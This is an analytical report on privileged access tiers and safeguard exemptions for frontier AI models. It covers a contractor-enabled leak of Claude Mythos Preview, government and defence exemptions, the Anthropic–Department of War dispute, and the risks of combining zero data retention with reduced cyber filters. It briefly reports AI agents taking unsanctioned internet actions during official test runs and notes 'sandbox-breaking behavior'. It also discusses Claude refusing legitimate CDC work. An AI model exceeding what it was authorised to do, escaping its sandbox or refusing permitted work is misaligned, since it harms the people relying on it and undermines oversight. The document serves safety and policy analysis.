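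A check on who was using the model wouldn't have these problems. Anthropic could have compared the accounts sending requests to Mythos Preview with a list of approved accounts, without reading any prompts. So few organisations were involved that a person could have done this by hand daily. The check would fail only if the worker's account was on the list. Anthropic would then have needed to notice several people using that account, perhaps from different places or at odd hours. It isn't known whether Anthropic or the vendor made any such checks.

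### How much one case can show

The case is strong evidence that a developer can't tell from its list of approved customers how many people can use a restricted model, because the list leaves out suppliers and their workers. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The outsiders didn't get access through any of those companies, but his reasoning also applies to suppliers. If 1,000 people can reach a model and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing on that access in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

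Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China had already breached the model too. This doesn't follow, because the group had a member with working permission, and an intelligence service would first need to recruit such a person, plant one or steal the permission. A capable service could do any of these, and would have far more patience and money than the hobbyists. But while the case is evidence of weak access controls, it isn't evidence that anyone else got in. Pia Hüsch of RUSI made the point more carefully to Hart, saying the episode illustrates how many people could do this, even without sophisticated means.

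One incident is not enough to estimate how often outsiders gain access through contractors. There is no public count of Anthropic's vendors, their workers or the permissions they hold, and vendors that kept their access secure don't get news coverage. The known case is also likely to be milder than the typical one. It became public because somebody involved chose to talk to a reporter, which a person using the model for extortion would be unlikely to do. So the lack of reported harm in April is weak evidence of how much harm the same route could cause.

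The case is also an imperfect guide to customers who get weaker safeguards. The worker was a supplier with access, for testing, to models not yet on sale. An enterprise customer with relaxed filters has a different contract and usually its own security team. But such a customer also hires contractors, and a developer that has checked only the customer knows no more about those contractors than Anthropic apparently knew about this one.

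## Government customers and official testers

Governments do things that developers forbid almost everyone else to do, such as breaking into foreign computer networks. To serve them, developers have trained models to refuse less, loosened their usage rules, and supplied models for use on systems whose traffic they can't read. Official testers such as the UK AI Security Institute need a different exemption, because they can't measure what a model can do while filters are blocking its answers.

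### Claude Gov and the written exceptions

Anthropic first loosened its rules for governments in 2024. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking or identifying covert influence campaigns. The exceptions expanded the agencies' permitted uses without changing the model.

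Anthropic also changed the model itself for national security customers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the company announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" but went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Analysts who work only with classified documents need a model that will process them.

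The best evidence on the other safeguards comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Gov with commercial Claude. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on defence systems. Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not dispute it.

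The remaining safeguards are the model's training and a usage policy that Anthropic cannot enforce technically. The policy is also looser than the public one. In January 2026, the version for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, which gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example and keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations". The page may describe only the usual exception, or Anthropic may not regard a lawful military operation as malicious. Either way, anyone relying on the page would have underestimated what the military could do with Claude.

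The page also limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one level below the protections Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It is unclear how this limit applied to Claude Gov.

When deciding whether to grant a government agency an exception, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse and mistakes, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. A company applying for trusted access mainly has to prove who it is, but a defence ministry's identity is not in doubt, so it makes sense to ask who could stop it from misusing the model.

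Ordinary safeguards can also interfere with government work. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals were later used as evidence against Anthropic, though the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the fix.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

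In autumn 2025, the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was discussing adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

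Developers seldom have to define misuse when the attacker is a stranger, because a criminal who asks for ransomware is breaking the law as well as the developer's rules. But a government can act lawfully by its own account and still do something the developer thinks is dangerous, so the government and the developer were arguing about whose judgment should count.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for instance, lawfully buy many separate datasets and have a model combine them into a profile of each resident.

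The argument about weapons seems the stronger one for a developer to make, because Anthropic knows more than its customer about how Claude fails. The argument about surveillance is partly a political judgment. A company has no special authority on political questions, though it can still decline to sell.

The government held that a supplier should have no say in military operations. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. In a crisis, that could lead to deaths. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general,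 Todd Blanche, as saying that the military needs full access to models in its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the department. This is partly an argument about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

Anthropic accepted some of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

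Both positions have a weakness. A government is the first judge of whether its own classified work is lawful, and few outsiders can check. Anthropic could not enforce or even monitor the limits it was defending, so it was asking the department for a promise to respect them. The promise still had some value, because officials who broke it would have breached a contract.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

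Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formalised it on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court and got opposite results.

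In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the defence procurement law in that case covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly.

In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. The department tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that nothing in its record explained why those tests would be inadequate. The tests cover only a sample of possible prompts, so they could miss a well-hidden flaw, but Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could also slip something into an update undetected.

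On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require a bad motive. The court found that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, presumably the CDC. It also cited a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. In the incident Lin considered, she had treated it as undisputed that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection.

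The two courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court found that Hegseth acted because contract negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes its ruling, defence contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop that use if the department tells them to.

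The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the designation. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

Seventeen former senior national security officials backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The treatment of Claude's refusals at the CDC supports their concern. Claude was behaving as it would for any member of the public, but a safeguard's side effects became a reason to distrust the supplier. A developer that wants government customers now has a reason to remove such refusals before an agency complains.

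### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main terms, which the company amended on 2 March. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept, but OpenAI keeps more technical control. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working on the deployment. It says it won't supply versions with the guardrails off.

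The table compares this with Anthropic's arrangements. The column on OpenAI rests on the company's own description.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on defence systems | OpenAI's defence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time checks | Detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it | Record risk scores but can't intervene | Check whether use stays within OpenAI's limits |
| Who sees the results | Anthropic | Not Anthropic | OpenAI |
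| Who can read prompts | Approved Anthropic reviewers, with exceptions for some customers | Not Anthropic | Not specified |
| Who can change the safeguards during use | Anthropic | Not Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Permitted use | Standard usage policy | Looser policy with two firm bans | All lawful purposes, with limits on weapons, surveillance and high-stakes decisions |

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. This is probably true for misuse that its own classifiers detect, since the company can act on it. But a classifier may not be able to tell lawful from unlawful surveillance. If an analyst asks for a summary of a thousand messages, the text may not show whether the senders are Americans or whether a judge approved the collection. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published. Outsiders cannot test either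 OpenAI's claim or Amodei's.

The contract is also weaker than OpenAI's summary suggests. OpenAI says it doesn't allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the department could perhaps loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The clause cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but its reference to "Department policy" is undated.

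OpenAI also argues that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, and that the contract doesn't cover on-device models. The argument is convincing for a drone that loses its connection but less so for one that stays online.

The surveillance clause, which the two sides strengthened in March, is firmer. It covers personal data that the government buys commercially, which partly addresses Anthropic's concern, but it bans only intentional surveillance. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

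The appeals court's reasoning looks odd given OpenAI's continuing control. The court worried that Anthropic could influence a model it had trained and might later update. But OpenAI can change the classifiers around its models while the military is using them, which gives it more influence over a running system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department accepted that influence from OpenAI, which suggests that technical control was not its main objection to Anthropic.

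### An official who abuses government access

The dispute was about official policy, but government employees can also misuse a model for personal reasons. Suppose an intelligence analyst uses Claude Gov to track a former partner. Both his agency and Anthropic would call that misuse.

Anthropic could not detect this misuse. The risk scores might reveal it if the safeguard rates the requests as risky and someone in the government reads the scores. The safeguard may not rate them as risky, because tracking people is part of the analyst's job. As with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the employer is better placed than the developer to catch the misuse.

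This doesn't work if the analyst's superiors want the search done. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice, but secrecy rules would probably limit whom they could tell. With Claude Gov, any check would have to come from inspectors, courts or legislators, who would first need to learn that something was wrong. Similar questions arise for the agencies that get less restricted models through OpenAI's trusted-access programme, although OpenAI at least says it monitors that use.

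### Why testers need the filters off

Before the defence department approves a new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with baselines and people's answers. These tests, which Anthropic doesn't supervise, are meant to show whether the model is fit for the department's purposes. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models for danger, including how much a model could help someone who wanted to do harm.

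Official testers need more than ordinary access to measure a model's ability. In Anthropic's test of its access tiers, a tester with the ordinary version of Claude Opus 5.5 would have learned that the filters worked but almost nothing about what the model could do. If the model itself refuses, as GPT-5.6 Sol mostly did, testers may also need a helpful-only copy like the ones OpenAI gave SecureBio.

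A government institute is easier to vet than its staff and contractors, because the institute itself is very unlikely to be a criminal front. In April, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through someone who had evaluated Anthropic's models.

Testers also have a good reason to keep their logs private, because a developer that can read their prompts could train its next model to do well on those questions. But a developer that can't read the prompts can't notice when a test goes wrong.

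### The test runs of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs with reduced filtering. In 10 of them, the AI took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. No malicious user was involved and the testers had official status, so stricter vetting would not have helped.

About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. At 8%, a tester who did ten similar runs would have a better than even chance of at least one such action.

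The 19 actions were also concentrated in 10 of the 122 runs. They would have affected about 18 runs if they had been scattered at random. Once the AI had taken one unsanctioned action in a run, it was apparently more likely to take another. Stopping each run at its first unsanctioned action would have prevented nine of the 19.

It is harder to judge how many of them ordinary filters would have prevented. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins during its own security tests, which it disclosed that same month. But a filter that looks for attack code could miss a routine-looking action, such as filling in a web form, that is wrong only because nobody authorised it.

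Testers need other protections when the filters are off. They can cut the test system off from the internet, allow it to reach only approved addresses, or have a person or separate program watch the run and stop it if necessary. Cutting the connection is safest, but it can make a test less realistic, because an agent that normally works online may behave differently without a network. Outside systems belong to people who never agreed to the test, so the tester should have to justify any connection before the run starts.

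## How one customer status can remove several safeguards at once

Developers stack safeguards because each one sometimes fails, and this works as long as they fail for different reasons. A correlated exemption is a single customer status that switches off several safeguards at once. Anyone who obtains that status, honestly or not, only has to get past the safeguards that remain.

A single contract may remove several safeguards, as in the arrangement for Claude Gov. One exemption may also entitle a customer to another, and some firms need more than one. FIS, a financial technology company, tested Anthropic's strongest models on its own systems through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also quotes the company in support of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. A company that handles other people's payments has good reasons to want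 both a model that will attack its software and logs that nobody else holds.

### Which layers each arrangement changes

The table compares the main arrangements with the five layers of safeguards that an ordinary user faces. "Review and bans" means that staff read flagged conversations and close accounts. "Moved" means that the customer now does the job.

| Arrangement | Vetting | Real-time classifier | Refusal training | Retained logs | Review and bans |
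|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Kept | Kept, with little effect in the attack studies | Weakened or removed | Kept | Kept |
| Azure, with both filters and monitoring modified | Kept, stricter | Removed | Kept | Removed | Weakened |
| Claude Fable with temporary zero data retention (ZDR) | Kept, stricter | Kept | Kept | Removed | Weakened |
| EFS | Kept, stricter | Kept | Kept | Moved | Partly moved |
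| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Kept, stricter | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Red Team Access with ZDR | Kept, stricter | Weakened | Kept | Removed | Weakened |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red, using GPT-5.6-Cyber | Kept, stricter | Weakened | Weakened | Kept, unless the customer also has ZDR | Kept |
| Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor | Removed for the outsiders | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
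| Claude Gov on defence systems | Kept, in a different form | Removed | Weakened | Moved | Moved |
| Helpful-only GPT-6 Astra for SecureBio | Kept, stricter | Removed | Removed | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of these customers go through more vetting than the public but face fewer checks afterward, so a vetting mistake is more serious than it would be with an ordinary account.

Logs and bans nearly always weaken together, because reviewers rely on logs to decide whom to ban. Zero data retention (ZDR) formally removes only the logs, but the developer also loses much of its ability to ban customers for misuse.

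Microsoft may never have granted the pair of exemptions in the Azure row, but Anthropic's published rules explicitly allow customers to combine reduced blocking with ZDR.

### Reduced cyber blocking without stored logs

In July 2026, Anthropic still did not apply both exemptions to the same request. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* stated that the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) required data retention, though a company with zero data retention (ZDR) could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

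Anthropic dropped this separation in October. Its December guide still generally requires retention from CVP members, but an organisation exempt from retention on Fable or Mythos models may use the CVP with ZDR on all models in the programme, for internal use. Every CVP tier includes Mythos, whereas the temporary waiver on Anthropic's Covered Models page applies only to Fable. Read literally, these rules let a company excused from retention on Fable join the CVP and then use Mythos without retention too.

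On Amazon Bedrock, customers currently get the two exemptions together. The CVP by default requires people to review automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. The December guide names EFS as the requirement for Bedrock customers, but explains that for now Anthropic admits organisations with a retention exemption. Nobody at Anthropic would review these organisations' flags anyway, so the missing feature doesn't affect them. This is a sensible way round a technical problem, but it means the Bedrock customers with the loosest cyber filters are also the ones whose prompts Anthropic doesn't keep.

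The usual biology filters, the usage policy and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply. Anthropic has also vetted the customer for the CVP and separately judged it eligible for the retention exemption.

The tier determines how much of the cyber filter remains. Ordinary customers face safeguards that block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In Anthropic's CyScenarioBench test, the filters stopped nearly all attacks under Defense Access but none under Red Team Access. Under Red Team Access, they should still block the worst actions, such as deploying ransomware. Helton, whom Anthropic approved under the older single tier, thought the ban on writing ransomware worked more as a suggestion than a hard control, though this is one user's experience of a version that has since been replaced.

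Refusal training is still in place, but it seems to offer little protection here, because Opus 5.5 completed about two-thirds of the attack tasks once the outside filters were removed.

The arrangement covers only internal use, so a penetration testing firm can't use it for clients. Anthropic describes the Fable waiver as a temporary transition to EFS but gives no end date. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw CVP access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

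ZDR makes two of these conditions hard to enforce. Suppose a tester at a bank uses the model against an unrelated company. This breaks the rule on internal use, but a classifier can't tell who owns the network in a request, and Anthropic has no stored conversation to check for clues. Anthropic can withdraw access only if it notices a violation, and under Red Team Access it would mostly find violations among the few requests that the remaining filters catch.

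This combination would be hard for a criminal front to get, because it would have to pass as both a security team and a company with serious privacy obligations. The more realistic risks are a genuine customer's employee and someone who has stolen that customer's credentials. In both cases, the best hope is that the customer keeps its own logs.

### How good the vetting has to be

An illustrative calculation shows why the number of removed layers matters. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers: the classifier, refusal training and monitoring of stored logs. Each misses 10% of attacks, and they fail independently. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through. If a customer's status removes two of the layers, 10% get through.

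Let q be the share of attackers whom vetting wrongly admits to that status, and suppose that the rest fall back on ordinary accounts. The total share of attacks that get through is then:

(1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.1

At q = 1%, this comes to 0.00099 + 0.001, or about 0.2%. The total doubles, and half of it comes from the 1% of attackers with privileged status. If the status removes all three layers, every attack by these people gets through, and a vetting error rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough for them to account for as many successful attacks as everyone else combined.

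| Share of attackers with the status (q) | One layer removed | Two layers removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.60% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 10% |

Let q be the chance that vetting approves an attacker, R the chance that an attack gets past the layers the status removes, and K the chance that it gets past the layers that stay. An ordinary attack succeeds with probability K × R and a privileged one with probability K. The two routes produce the same expected number of successful attacks when q × K = (1 − q) × K × R. K cancels, so for small values q is roughly equal to R. Vetting therefore has to be about as reliable as all the removed layers together to keep the privileged route from producing more successful attacks than the ordinary one. If the same approval also removes another layer that misses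 one attack in ten, q must be ten times smaller. Strengthening the layers that stay reduces the total harm but doesn't change this requirement.

Anthropic's test suggests roughly where members who combine its access programs with ZDR fall in the table. Red Team Access removed nearly all the protection that the classifiers and the model provided against attacks like those in the test, so a member who also has ZDR is close to the last column. Under Defense Access, the model completed 8% of the tasks, about 12% of what it could do without safeguards, so a member who also has ZDR is close to the middle column.

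In practice, q has to cover everyone who ends up with the status, so even perfect vetting of applicants would not bring it to zero. A malicious insider passes because his employer is genuine, and someone who steals an account is never vetted.

None of the three companies appears to have published a figure for q. Even the share of impostors who pass vetting would take a lot of work to measure. To show with 95% confidence that vetting admits fewer than one impostor in 1,000, a developer would have to submit about 3,000 realistic false applications and have every one rejected.

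### Objections to the sum

Vetted customers have much more to lose than strangers, since a firm that abused its access could lose its contract, be sued, or face prosecution. This probably keeps q well below what one would infer from a naive reading of the sum, because few criminals will operate through a company that the police can trace.

But deterrence does little against a foreign intelligence service, and someone using stolen credentials appears in the records under the customer's name. Microsoft needed months to trace the members of Storm-2139, some of whom lived in countries where a US judgment may have little effect. An insider is easier to trace if somebody kept a record. Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic would have no transcripts to give to a court.

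The sum also gives only the share of attempts that succeed, and there may be few attackers. If ten people a year made one attempt each, a total of 0.2% would mean one success every fifty years on average, compared with one every hundred years without the privileged route. On those numbers, a developer could reasonably decide that the benefit to thousands of defenders was worth the added risk.

Missing logs matter most when attackers try more than once, as real attackers do. Suppose the developer bans ordinary attackers after two tries, while privileged attackers, whose conversations nobody stores, get twenty. At q = 1% with two layers removed, the total rises to 1.1%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the privileged route. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, so 1% would be about eight accounts.

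A more technical objection is that layers are never fully independent, since a cleverly worded request may fool both the classifier and the model. If so, the ordinary route lets through more than 0.1%. If it lets through 1%, then with two layers removed, q could reach about 10% before the privileged route contributed as much as the ordinary one. The objection is correct, and it makes exemptions look less dangerous by comparison, but only because the ordinary safeguards would be ten times worse than assumed.

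Removing the filters can change very little or almost everything, depending on how often the model itself refuses, as the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed. The 10% for each layer is a placeholder. To know how much protection an exemption removes, a developer has to measure the layers in combination, on the model the exemption will apply to.

### Comparing the remedies

Banning combinations outright would be the simplest remedy, but it has drawbacks. A security team's prompts may contain source code and a list of unfixed flaws. An opinion article in TechRadar notes that such findings are themselves sensitive, and a copy held by the developer could also be stolen. Customers may also leave. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's June retention rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the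 new models.

Approving each exemption separately lowers the risk. Suppose two reviews each wrongly admit 1% of attackers, independently, and passing each review removes one safeguard layer. Only one attacker in 10,000 then gets both exemptions, and the total in the example falls from 0.2% to 0.12%. Microsoft has separate forms for filters and monitoring, and OpenAI grants ZDR separately from Daybreak. Anthropic separates approval by field, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to their own verification programme.

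Separate reviews add protection only if they check different evidence. If both reviewers look at the same company registration and website, a front company that fools one will fool the other. Each review can also reach a reasonable decision without anyone checking what protection remains once both exemptions apply, so someone at the developer would have to be responsible for that check. The customer may have a similar gap, because its lawyers may have asked for ZDR and its security team for the CVP. A TechRadar article recommends that each company name one person who can cut off access without convening a committee.

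Anthropic's July rule was stricter than requiring separate approval for each exemption, because a company that had both still could not use them together. The bank could use ZDR for its client files and accept retention only in the workspace where its testers attack the bank's own software. This protects most of the bank's secrets, but not its testers' findings.

**A substitute for every layer removed** would also address that problem. OpenAI already requires one for GPT-6 Cyber, where customers with ZDR must set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic intends EFS to serve the same purpose, but it was still in public beta in late November. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS covers requests sent through the Messages API, Anthropic's main programming interface. EFS doesn't automatically cover data stored by other features, such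 as uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. A company that relies on EFS needs to find out who holds and checks those records.

A substitute safeguard can be useful even if it is weaker than the layer it replaces. If the status removes all three layers, adding a monitor that misses 30% of attacks raises the tolerable error rate in vetting from one in 1,000 to about one in 300. But if a dishonest customer can see alerts about its own activity, the monitor may miss nearly all of its attacks, which would eliminate the gain.

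Alerts that bypass the customer are meant for this case. EFS partly does this by notifying Anthropic as well as the customer. As Abdullahi describes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which sees only metadata, such as the category of harm. This is adequate for most customers. A bank's fraud department, for example, has no reason to trigger a cyber alert, so one would stand out.

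This works much less well for a CVP member. Its testers attack systems all day, so Anthropic learns almost nothing from the category "cyber". The alerts also go to the security team, where the people with reduced blocking work. A dishonest tester might review his own alert, or be friends with the colleague who does. Sending alerts to the customer's internal auditors would be an easy improvement. If the customer itself is malicious, someone outside it has to be able to read the flagged text. That could be an independent reviewer with the right clearances, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules. Banks may be open to this in some form, since the group that advised Anthropic on EFS also discussed when, if ever, a human may look at the data.

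**Seat limits** reduce the number of people who could abuse access from inside a customer organisation. If the limit of 25 people in the top tier applied to all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations, at most about 5,000 people would have that access. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of abusing it each year, the chance of at least one case in a year would be 39%. With 250 people per organisation, it would be 99%. Seat limits do nothing against a front company, which may need only one seat. Limiting how much each seat can do would help more against a front company, but would also inconvenience honest testers who run agents overnight.

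**Expiry dates** deal with exemptions that last longer than the reasons for them. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without new approval for the models they already used, and the contractor behind the Mythos Preview case may have kept a permission that someone should have withdrawn. Anthropic has the right to withdraw access, but someone has to decide to use it, whereas an expiry date takes effect even if nobody notices a problem. If a developer reviewed each exemption for renewal every six months and each review caught half of the remaining impostors, an impostor would keep access for a year on average. Each review would have to consider all of a customer's exemptions together, because a customer may have had one when it first applied and three by the time it renews.

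## How well safeguards for privileged customers have been assessed

Developers can test a privileged tier in three ways that are easy to confuse. A capability test shows what the model can do without its safeguards. A filter test shows how much of that ability the remaining filters block. A vetting test, such as submitting sham applications, shows whether the wrong people can get into the tier, which the other two tests don't measure.

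Anthropic has published capability tests and filter tests for its privileged tiers, but it doesn't appear to have published a vetting test, which its rules once came close to requiring.

### The 2025 standard for trusted users

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set a deployment standard with seven criteria for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The criterion on trusted users required Anthropic to decide when it might share a version with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response.

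Taken literally, this is demanding. If the public safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attackers, the controls around the trusted version would also have to stop about 99 in 100. To show that they do, Anthropic would have to estimate how often the controls fail, in combination, against someone trying to get in, rather than just list them.

A second exemption, such as zero data retention (ZDR), makes the demonstration harder, because the remaining controls have to make up for both losses.

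The idea goes back at least to October 2024, when Anthropic published non-binding plans to vet potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of what they wanted to do. This vetting would be "a compensating control" wherever Anthropic adjusted its usual safeguards.

The 2025 clause applied only to the weapons capabilities that triggered the standard, though. For hacking, Anthropic had only committed to keep assessing the risk and to consider tiered access. The clause therefore covered the biology exemptions of 2025, but it wouldn't strictly have covered the Cyber Verification Program (CVP).

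Anthropic also did not have to red-team the trusted version. The red-teaming criterion concerned "generally accessible systems", for which Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Attacking the trusted version would have been a natural way to demonstrate equivalence, but Anthropic could make a written argument instead, and its 2025 safeguards report did roughly that. The company was more direct about fine-tuning, acknowledging in a footnote that red-teaming tests might be impossible to pass if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation. This is consistent with the results of attacks on commercial services.

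### What version 3 kept

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, no longer requires Anthropic to show that controls on trusted users make up for the protection lost by exempting them from safeguards. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, which include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards".

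Anthropic also promises measures that are "equally or more robust" over time. A more generous reading is that this rules out vetting much weaker than the filters it replaces, since that would make the whole arrangement less robust than before. This reading is defensible, but it gives an outsider little to check.

Anthropic replaced fixed safety levels with a more flexible approach, in which it argues its case in regular Risk Reports. The change wasn't aimed at trusted users in particular, but the argument for equivalence could now appear in these reports. Each report must describe the safeguards on every model it covers and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic must then follow that description or report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones.

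The 30-day retention rule will be a good test of this promise, because Anthropic waived it for some Fable customers weeks after defending it in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027. That report should explain whether the company thinks its other controls on those customers are as good as stored logs, or accepts a somewhat higher risk.

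The policy's thresholds still don't cover hacking. Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic assesses its models' hacking skills when it releases them, but the policy doesn't require it to make a safety case for the CVP.

Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. The main text of version 3.4 doesn't repeat this requirement. Such a document probably wouldn't have prevented the access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor in April, since someone can easily grant the wrong permission even when the plan is well written.

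### Which version testers attacked

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, but the results for the two versions answer different questions.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations compared with the previous version. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

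This division makes some sense. Anyone can use Fable, so a jailbreak there matters most. A jailbreak of Mythos gains an attacker less, though still something, because Mythos already answers more. Members of the CVP still face the biology blocks, and Red Team Access keeps a few cyber blocks too. How well those blocks hold against a skilled member is a separate question from how well Fable holds against the public.

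Tests of the November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do) tested the underlying model before release. METR reported on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, judging by the headings in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card. Outsiders therefore did examine the model that privileged customers use, but to assess its abilities.

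Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, although early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks. The drop alone can't show whether this is true. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them from attackers. Fable 5.2 would block about 450. If those still include all 20 attacker requests, only honest users benefit from the change. If they include only nine, the filter has become looser for attackers too. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the safeguards with attacks, which Anthropic presumably did before making the claim.

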